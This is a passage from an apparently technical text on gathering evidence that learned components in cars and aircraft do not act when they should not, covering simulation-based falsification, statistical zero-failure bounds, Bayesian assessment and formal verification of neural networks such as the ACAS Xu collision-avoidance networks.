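Developers can search for a case in which the component does what it should not, instead of spreading tests across C. They do this mostly in simulation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulation as the standard approach for driving systems because time, resources and the law severely limit physical tests.

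In one common method, falsification, developers turn the claim into a number that becomes negative when the claim fails. For the steel plate, this margin could be 0.25 g minus the peak braking that the system adds. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scene, such as a standard plate at midday.
2. Simulate the drive and calculate the margin.
3. Change the scene slightly, for example by lowering the sun.
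4. Keep the change if the margin shrinks, and repeat from the new scene.

Suppose the system adds 0.02 g of braking at midday, 0.09 g with a lower sun and 0.17 g when there is also a guardrail. The search continues in that direction and finds a bend where the system adds 0.31 g, which disproves the claim. If braking instead jumps straight from zero to 0.9 g, developers cannot tell from the margin that a failure is near. They can then use the network's confidence that an obstacle is present, which usually rises before the system brakes.

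The most extreme failure may be one that almost never happens. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), it uses reinforcement learning, and aircraft collision avoidance was one of its first applications. At each moment t of a simulated encounter, the search chooses a disturbance dₜ, such as a turn by the intruder or an error in a sensor reading. It tries to solve

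$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(d_t) \quad \text{such that the encounter ends in failure}$$

Here p(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance. For a claim of non-action, a failure could be the system advising "clear of conflict" while an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Suppose one failure needs three independent sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100, while another needs a single sharp turn with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The first has a probability of one in a million, so the search ranks the second higher, as it is 100 times as likely. Both figures depend on the probabilities in the simulation, so the ranking may be wrong if real intruders turn sharply more often than simulated ones.

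*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes how researchers later applied adaptive stress testing to driving simulators and electric ferries, and how their aim shifted from finding any failure to finding varied failures.

Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, tested networks that convert camera images into electrical stimulation for medical implants in blind patients. The outputs must not exceed limits on charge, total current and the number of active electrodes, so each limit defines something the network must not do. Their search rotated, blurred or brightened images, recorded every output that broke a limit, and kept an altered image for further changes if it increased coverage.

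The researchers gave each way of guiding the search the same running time. Searches guided by two output-based measures found the best combination of number and variety of violations, ahead of those guided by five kinds of neuron coverage. One measure divides each output by its safety limit and sorts the ratios into bands. The search then keeps images that reach a new band, including those that come closer to the limit without breaking it. A simpler strategy made small changes to the image that had already produced the most violations. It found many more violations, but they were nearly all alike, so a developer who chose it for the number of violations alone would have learned about little more than one fault.

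An emergency brake differs in many ways from an implant, but its developers could likewise sort tests by how close the added braking comes to 0.25 g. They could also search several candidate networks for violations, giving each the same search time. Downing and colleagues did this with their implant networks and found fewer violations in those trained with a penalty on long or frequent pulses.

### When the search finds nothing

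A search that finds no failure is stronger evidence that none exists if the search would probably have found one. Developers can calculate this probability for a random search. Suppose the brake fails whenever three of the ten parameters take particular values, which happens in one combination out of 64. The chance that 300 random tests all miss the failure is (63/64)³⁰⁰, or just under 1 per cent. If the failure needs particular values of all ten parameters, even 10,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

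A guided search should do better, but each test depends on the results of earlier ones, so its chance of success is harder to calculate and developers cannot derive an error rate by treating the tests as a random sample. They can measure how well the search works by running it on networks with known faults, such as an old version that braked at certain plates or one that they have deliberately damaged. A day without a counterexample in the new version is encouraging if the search finds 19 out of 20 known faults within a day, but means little if it finds only 5. Planted faults also have to resemble real ones, which is hard to establish.

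The result also depends on how realistic the simulator is. An unrealistic simulator can produce false alarms, for example because its plates shine more than real ones. These waste time, but engineers can check them by recreating the scene on a track. Missed failures are more serious. If the simulator doesn't model how radar signals bounce between a wet plate and a guardrail, the search can't find false activations caused by those reflections, and engineers will have no counterexample to check.

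The problem is smaller for ACAS Xu, whose network receives five measurements, because a simulator only has to produce plausible positions, speeds and sensor errors. For a camera, it has to produce millions of pixel values that affect the network as a real scene would. Developers can check the simulator by running the same scenes on a track and in simulation. For the standard steel plate, they would check that the simulated car adds about as much braking as the real one at each speed. The comparison should include scenes in which the real car brakes falsely, because otherwise a simulator in which no car ever brakes would agree perfectly. Agreement on dry plates is weak evidence of agreement on wet ones, so the simulator needs its own coverage argument.

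### Dimensions that nobody listed

The ten parameters for the steel plate don't include the car's load. Heavy luggage can tilt the front of a car upwards by a degree or so, and from 47 m away a plate is only about 0.6 degrees below the radar's horizontal line of sight. The load could therefore change how the plate appears to the radar. Developers could run all 1,048,576 combinations in an empty car and report complete coverage, but they would have no evidence about a loaded one. A search would also miss the effect of load, because it can change only the parameters that the simulator contains.

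A coverage argument can therefore support the claim that the brake will not fire at plates across the listed conditions, if each combination has enough tests. It cannot show that the list is complete. Developers can extend the list by studying accident reports, asking drivers, or having a second team write one independently, but these methods add only dimensions that somebody has noticed.

Test results sometimes show that a dimension is missing. If the brake fires in 3 of 20 runs although all ten parameters have the same values, an unlisted condition that affects it must differ between the runs. The developers can look for that condition, add it to the list and test again. Wiesbrock uses a related idea, a "uniformity hypothesis", to decide when a description of the operating domain is detailed enough. The check works only if the unlisted conditions vary. The load, the tyres and the age of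 the sensors barely change over twenty runs in one car on one afternoon, so developers should spread the repeated runs over different cars, places and days.

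## Statistical evidence from trials without an activation

After choosing which conditions to test, developers have to decide how many trials are enough. If an emergency brake stays off in 100 runs over steel plates, they can't tell from those runs whether it never fires at a plate or fires once in a thousand times. But the runs do rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a firing rate above about 3 per cent.

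### The bound for zero activations

Let p be the probability that the brake fires in one trial. If the trials are independent, the brake stays off in all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below p with 95 per cent confidence, developers need enough trials that a brake with rate p would get through them at most 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

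The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The ISO 21448 formula for the length of a test drive is the same calculation, with kilometres in place of trials.

| Rate to rule out | Trials without an activation | Time on a track at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |
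| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 570 years |

If a million cars each meet the condition 300 times a year, the manufacturer would need a false activation rate of one in 10 million encounters to keep the total to 30 a year.

The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that this particular brake meets the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that working out that probability requires a view of the failure rate formed before the test.

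A brake that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If it activates on average once in 2,000 trials, half the rate permitted in the second row, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an activation. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would need a true rate of about one in 58,000. Developers can decide in advance to allow one activation, but they then need about 4,740 trials.

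### Rates too low to test

For an aircraft system allowed one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the bound requires about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that better statistics cannot make the testing time practical. Their example is a system allowed one failure per billion ten-hour missions. Testing one unit would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 units in parallel would still take 114 years.

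Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, in which they repair a program after each failure, fit a trend to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate it to the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. Over six versions, one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. According to the fitted trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs alone would take over 300,000 years to cause a failure.

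Another possible shortcut is to combine two components that must both fail before the system does. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. Testers can measure how often each component fails, but the calculated joint rate assumes independence. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

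Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version of a program fails on an input, another version is more likely to fail on it too. Two networks trained on the same photographs would probably also share difficult inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should conclude from a clean record. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

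$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of a billion more reaches 50 per cent. A requirement of one failure in a billion hours is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

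Standards bodies have accepted this point in different ways. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software because, according to an early version of the standard, no method of estimating one gave trustworthy results. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline for British nuclear plants that capped the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands. Testers can demonstrate that figure with about 30,000 trials, and the plant's designers have to achieve any further safety by other means.

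*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. It calculates how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. It assumes a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
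|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The number of years depends on the fleet. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, and Zhao and colleagues put the total for Waymo, the project's successor, at over 20 million by 2020. The right-hand column is more relevant to false braking, which is usually harmless and much more frequent than a fatal crash. A test fleet can drive far enough to establish a false-braking rate of a few per million kilometres, but not the rate of deaths caused by false braking.

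### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation assumes independent trials, drawn from the conditions of real use, with software that does not change.

Track tests easily violate the first assumption. Suppose the developers make 3,000 runs over 30 plates, with 100 runs at each. If the network's response depends mainly on the plate, they have in effect made 30 trials. They can then rule out only rates above about one plate in ten, whereas the formula with n = 3,000 would give an upper bound of one in a thousand.

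Rare conditions cause trouble even when the trials reflect real use perfectly. False activations under a narrow condition C, such as a wet plate at night, are only some of all false activations, so

$$P(A \mid C) \le \frac{P(A)}{P(C)}$$

If the brake fires on at most 0.1 per cent of all plates, and wet nights account for 5 per cent of plates, then it fires on at most 2 per cent of plates on wet nights. If a condition accounts for only one plate in 1,000, the brake could fire every time that condition occurs and still satisfy the overall bound.

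Conditions of use can also drift after the test, for example if road crews start using plates with a rough, reflective coating. Pai accepts that drift could change his sign detector's error rate, and recommends considering how long the mix of inputs is likely to stay stable.

Retraining violates the last assumption. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount. Engineers can regain confidence only through another long period without failure. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so in principle the count of clean trials returns to zero. A track in constant use can fit about 13,000 ten-minute runs into three months. A manufacturer that updates its network every quarter could therefore never support a claimed failure probability below about one in 4,300 per run with track trials alone.

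Zhao and colleagues propose a less drastic treatment, which assumes that the failure rates before and after an update are different but related. If the assessor can justify some belief about that relation, such as a probability that the new version is no worse, the old trials still provide some evidence about the new version. For a retrained network, the assessor needs separate evidence for that belief, for example from running both versions on the same recordings.

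### Testing under the condition itself

Butler and Finelli's calculations include an exception, in which testing a system takes much less time than using it. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. The researchers set this case aside because real-time control systems are not like that. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as using it.

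Claims of non-action often concern rare conditions. If a car meets a steel plate once every 10,000 km, a test drive on ordinary roads would have to cover about 30 million km to encounter 2,995 plates. On a track, the developers can reach the same number in three weeks. They still need road data to estimate how often plates occur, but that is much easier to measure than how often the brake activates at them. The track runs provide evidence only about steel plates, not about other conditions such as bridge joints.

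Developers can also select the relevant trials from a log of real driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that decides whether to allow or stop a car's planned movement. The paper restricts the analysis to one "operational slice", for example urban driving on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 m/s, with one version of the software. Its worked example has 50,000 decisions in the slice, including two false interventions and two missed ones.

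If the decisions are independent, two false interventions in 50,000 decisions give an upper limit of about one in 8,000 on the rate of false interventions. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best". A monitor that decided ten times a second would make 50,000 decisions in less than an hour and a half of driving.

The log must also record which kind of error occurred. If it gives only a total of four errors, an assessor can't tell how many were false interventions. Salako and Muhammad show that cautious use of such coarse data can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, so treating all four as false interventions may not be safe.

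It can be hard to tell whether an intervention was false. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been needless, or it may have prevented a crash. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation, and the result depends on the simulator. Track tests avoid this problem because the testers know the plate is harmless.

When failures come from conditions too rare to wait for, developers can use importance sampling. They test the rare conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it. If inputs occur in use with probability p(x) and in the test with probability q(x), the estimated rate is

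$$\hat{P}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\in A]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A brake might fire half the time in a condition that makes up one encounter in 10,000, and never otherwise. Ordinary sampling would produce, on average, one activation in 20,000 trials. If half the trials use the rare condition, about a quarter of all trials produce an activation. Each activation is then weighted by 0.0002, the condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the trials, which gives the correct rate of 0.00005.

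Like the weighted average over wet and dry plates, the estimate is only as accurate as the frequencies used to calculate it. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models or detailed data. If a sample contains no activations, the formula gives a rate of exactly zero however few trials there were, so the developers also need an upper bound.

### Counting evidence from before the test

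The zero-activation bound does not use anything known about a brake before its first trial. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates that distribution with the trial results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when the trials produce no failures, a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience may largely determine the result.

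Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal ε, along with the lowest rate that is credible. Infinitely many distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. After n trials without a failure, that distribution places probability θ at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then at least

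$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If p is one in 1,000 and the goal ε is one in 10,000, the number of clean trials needed for 95 per cent confidence varies greatly with θ:

| Confidence before testing that the rate meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with weak prior confidence therefore needs more trials than the classical bound of 2,995. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a collection of template safety arguments, emphasises the other end of the table, where high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible level.

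Much therefore depends on how θ is estimated. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be good enough. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the expected probability of another success after n successes in n attempts, with no other knowledge. To reach 90 per cent by this rule, a developer needs eight earlier brakes that all met the goal of one in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 trials, or long experience in service, for each brake. A newly trained network may also differ too much from its predecessors for the comparison to hold.

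A simple conventional component offers stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that many autonomous vehicles have safety subsystems that only need to bring the vehicle to a stop, and that engineers may be able to verify these without machine learning. For false braking, the equivalent would be a conventional cap on deceleration. High confidence in the cap supports the claim that the car will not brake *hard* at a plate, but not the claim that the network will not respond to the plate.

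Later work deals with other weaknesses of the method. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than a bound on a rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for doubt about whether the trials are independent. Among other results, it finds that for autonomous vehicles, confidence in a bound can approach certainty even when some trials fail. A likely reason is that a few scattered failures show that outcomes vary from trial to trial, whereas completely dependent trials could also produce an unbroken series of successes.

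### From a safety objective to an error rate per image

Pai's detector for "No Entry" signs shows how engineers set the rate a learned component has to meet. The alert is a backup for pilots who are already watching for signs, so the safety assessment rates its malfunction as minor, with an objective of at most one malfunction per 1,000 flight hours, or 4 per 1,000 four-hour flights. A fault tree, a diagram of the ways a failure can arise, divides this allowance among the cockpit warning system, the controller, the hardware and the learned component. This gives the learned component its limit of 4 in 10,000 flights, or 2 in 10,000 signs.

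The detection window depends on how far the aircraft travels before it stops. At 30 knots, it travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 m while it brakes. The system must detect a sign from as far away as 85 m, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. If all 12 images have to fit into that time, the camera must supply about ten a second.

Pai then looks for a confirmation threshold and a miss rate per image that together satisfy the limit. With six detections needed out of 12, the binomial formula gives the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 when the network misses 12.4 per cent of images. He sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. An earlier study of the same system used the Poisson distribution instead and allowed the network to miss 19 per cent of images, with five detections needed. Under the binomial formula, that design would miss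 about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Both formulas treat the images as independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. He argues that he uses independence only to write the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the component on real, correlated sequences. This is reasonable as long as they test the requirement for whole signs as well as the one for single images, because a network with fully correlated errors could meet the single-image requirement and still miss one sign in ten. Under the zero-failure bound, verifying the limit of 2 in 10,000 directly requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss.

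### Spurious alerts

In Pai's fault tree, the sign detector can malfunction by failing to confirm a sign that is there or by confirming one that is not. The derivation covers only missed signs, because every scene Pai considers contains a sign, and he rules out false detections in such scenes by definition. He leaves false detections to future work and accepts that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

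The missing half, for spurious alerts, can be worked out in the same way. With a miss rate of 10 per cent per image, the detector misses about 1 sign in 10,000 flights, which leaves 3 in 10,000 flights for spurious alerts. The detector can miss an alert only when the aircraft passes a sign, about twice a flight, but it can give a spurious one at any time while the aircraft taxis. Twenty minutes of taxiing contain 1,000 windows of 1.2 seconds.

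Suppose the network reports a sign in 1 per cent of images that contain none. The binomial formula gives the chance of a spurious alert in one window if the errors are independent, but if they are fully correlated, the chance stays at 1 per cent whatever the threshold.

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Independent errors: chance per window | Expected alerts per flight | Fully correlated errors: chance per window | Expected alerts per flight |
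|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00021 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 6 (Pai's choice) | 0.0000000009 | 0.0000009 | 0.01 | 10 |

The limit is 0.0003 alerts per flight. With six detections needed, the same network's alert rate is either 1/300 of the limit or more than 30,000 times the limit, depending on an assumption that measuring the error rate per image does not test.

Real errors will lie between these extremes. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains a round red advertisement that the network mistakes for a sign in 90 per cent of images. Suppose also that its other errors are independent and slightly less common than before, so that the average error rate is still 1 per cent per image. The system now raises a false alert almost every time the aircraft passes such an advertisement, or about once a flight. Raising the threshold from three detections to six makes almost no difference.

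Developers should therefore count spurious alerts over whole taxi runs, with the post-processing switched on. To show a rate below 3 in 10,000 flights, they would need about 10,000 recorded taxi runs without a spurious alert. An airline could plausibly collect that many, but the recordings would have to come from many airports. Otherwise, the same advertisement at the same gate would appear in hundreds of recordings.

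### Guarantees that hold on average

Pai also calculates how many images the developers need to estimate the network's error rate. He takes the same kind of generalisation bound that EASA's guidance requests, in a two-sided form with 2/δ in place of 1/δ, and solves it for the number of images.

The network may miss at most 12.4 per cent of images in use and at most 10 per cent in the test. Pai sets the tolerance at half the difference between these limits, or 0.012, and δ at 0.001, which requires 26,393 independent images. At ten frames a second, 44 minutes of taxiing would supply that many frames, but far fewer independent ones.

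The bound holds for any distribution of inputs, and Pai notes that this makes it pessimistic. When errors are rare, it requires far more images than the zero-failure bound. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000 after a test without errors, the one-sided version of this formula requires about 1.5 million images, while the zero-failure bound requires 2,995.

Conformal prediction is another way to obtain a guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. Pai mentions work that uses it to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks. Applied to spurious detections, the basic procedure is short:

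1. Collect 999 images that contain no sign and that the developers did not use in training.
2. Record the network's confidence score for a sign in each image, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 990th score as the threshold, and report a sign only above it.

If a new image without a sign comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false detection is at most 1 per cent. Ties can only lower this chance. To limit it to one in a million, the developers would need at least 999,999 images without signs. Because the threshold comes only from such images, the procedure gives no guarantee about how many real signs the network will miss.

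Like a generalisation bound, conformal prediction limits only the average error rate over the images the system is likely to encounter. If red advertisements appear in fewer than one image in 100, the network can stay within the 1 per cent limit and still fail on all of them, just as a runway detector can fail on every image of a motorway.

The developers can get a limit for advertisements by running the same procedure on 999 images of them. The threshold will probably be higher, so the network will miss more real signs. The 1 per cent is also an average over advertisements like those in the collection, so one advertisement beside a taxiway could set off the alert every time an aircraft passes it.

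## Formal proof that an output cannot occur

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. It can therefore support a claim that the component never acts under the specified condition, even when infinitely many inputs meet that condition. A statistical limit, by contrast, applies to an average, so a component can meet it and still fail every time in one particular situation. A formal proof may be hard to find, and engineers must then work out how far it applies to a real car or aircraft.

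### A proof worked by hand

A verification program, or solver, takes a network f, a region C of inputs and a set A of forbidden outputs, and searches for an input in C whose output is in A. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that f cannot produce a forbidden output from any input in C. If it runs out of time first, the question remains open.

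Suppose a tiny network decides whether to brake for an object that lies flat on the road. Its only input x is the strength of the radar return, from 0 to 1, and its score is

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.2)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The car brakes if the score s exceeds 0.5, so A contains every score above 0.5. C is the whole range from 0 to 1.

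The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each step could take. The first term lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.2 lies between −0.2 and 0.8, the second term lies between 0 and 0.8. This shows only that the score cannot exceed 1 − 0 = 1, which does not prove that it stays within the limit of 0.5. The bound is loose because it takes x = 1 in the first term and x ≤ 0.2 in the second, and no single x satisfies both.

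Splitting the range at x = 0.2 solves the problem:

- From 0 to 0.2, the second term is zero, so s = x, which is at most 0.2.
- From 0.2 to 1, neither ReLU changes its input, so s = x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2.

Every x falls into one of the two parts, so the car never brakes for a flat object. The upper part needs the algebra as well as the split, because interval arithmetic alone does not cancel the two x's and would still give a bound of 1 there.

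### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Each ReLU in a network either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, each described by a linear formula. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Solvers avoid checking each case individually by ruling out large groups at once.

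In bound propagation, a solver encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then for any slope α between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Unlike interval bounds, straight-line bounds depend on x, so terms can cancel. In the example, the lower line gives s ≤ x − α(x − 0.2), whose right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.8α. With α = 0, the bound is 1, which is again useless. With α = 1, it is 0.2, which proves the claim without any split. The solver α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent, an optimisation method, to choose such slopes throughout a network. In 2026 it won the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

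Straight lines are not always tight enough. Suppose the score is instead ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.4), and the car brakes above 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2, but the best bound from straight lines is 0.32. Solvers then use branch-and-bound:

1. Bound the score over the whole region. Here the bound is 0.32, which does not settle the question.
2. Split the region, for example at x = 0.2, where the first ReLU switches on.
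3. Bound the score in each part. Here the bounds are 0 and 0.2, so the proof is complete.
4. If a part still has a bound above the limit, look for a counterexample in it, then split it again.

For a network with a few inputs, a solver can split the input ranges, as in this example. A network that takes images has thousands of inputs, so solvers usually split instead on whether a particular ReLU is on or off.

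### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's founding case is Katz and colleagues' study of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Engineers had developed these prototypes to replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table with networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, whereas earlier tools had verified networks with about 20 hidden neurons. Each one scores the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

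The solver Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It represents the input and output of each ReLU as two variables and lets them be temporarily inconsistent while it looks for a counterexample. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into a case where that ReLU is on and a case where it is off. In tests, splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

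| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 7.8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
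| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |

The counterexample for "weak left" confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples about a distant intruder reflected the networks' strong preference for repeating their previous advisory, which the engineers decided was acceptable. In those cases the solver had found a fault in the written requirement, which is a matter for validation.

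The head-on property covered only 42 of the 45 networks. The 2026 competition checked all 45, and the solvers found counterexamples to both versions for the other three. It would therefore be wrong to report that "the ACAS Xu networks never advise 'clear' for a head-on intruder". The three networks appear to be for encounters in which the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for a long time, so "clear of conflict" may be sensible advice even if the intruder is straight ahead.

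The competition also disproved the property on which Reluplex ran out of time, that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. An engineer who believed it because Reluplex had found no counterexample would have been wrong. Solvers have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes per network for the slower head-on property, while PyRAT, which came third in 2026, took at most 3.3 seconds on newer hardware.

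### What solvers could prove in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in 2025. Eleven competed in 2026. A solver earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. α,β-CROWN correctly answered 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

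| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small photographs, classified by a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
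| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions are easier because they allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny but contain more kinds of non-linear operation, which are harder to bound than ReLUs.

The size of the region matters more. In one benchmark, a solver must prove that a network recognises an indoor object from any camera position within a small distance of the original. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 such questions. A car at 80 km/h covers a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. If each proof covered that distance in both directions, developers would need over a million proofs to cover the car's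 approach to one steel plate, from 47 m to 24 m away. Those proofs would apply only to that plate, in that light and from that lane position.

### Conditions that nobody can write in pixels

No formula defines the set of images that show a pedestrian or a steel plate, so developers who want a proof about them need to define C another way. They can train a generator, a network that draws images from a short list of numbers. The solver treats the generator and the network under test as one larger network, and C becomes a range for each number on the list. In one benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance ahead of the camera, and four more numbers control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the solver checks whether the estimate is close to the requested distance. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the images are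 at most 64 pixels wide. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 8 of the 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12, and left one unresolved.

Another benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The property requires the output to stay within a margin of a linear formula. Nine solvers settled all 60 questions and found one counterexample.

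For a steel plate, a generator could take as inputs the distance, the position in the lane, the height of the sun and the wetness of the road. A proof would cover every combination of values in the chosen ranges, including a sun at 4 degrees that no tester tried. If the proof failed, the counterexample would give engineers conditions they could try to recreate on a track.

But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If its training photographs included no plates with a raised edge, it probably cannot produce an image of one. Even in a familiar scene, a real photograph will differ slightly from any generated image. Developers could measure how closely the generator reproduces new photographs, then extend the proof to all images within that distance of a generated one. The proof would then be much harder because it would again have to cover thousands of pixel inputs, and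 the distance would still be an estimate from a sample. A generator therefore needs the same kind of validation as a simulator.

### Rounding in the deployed network

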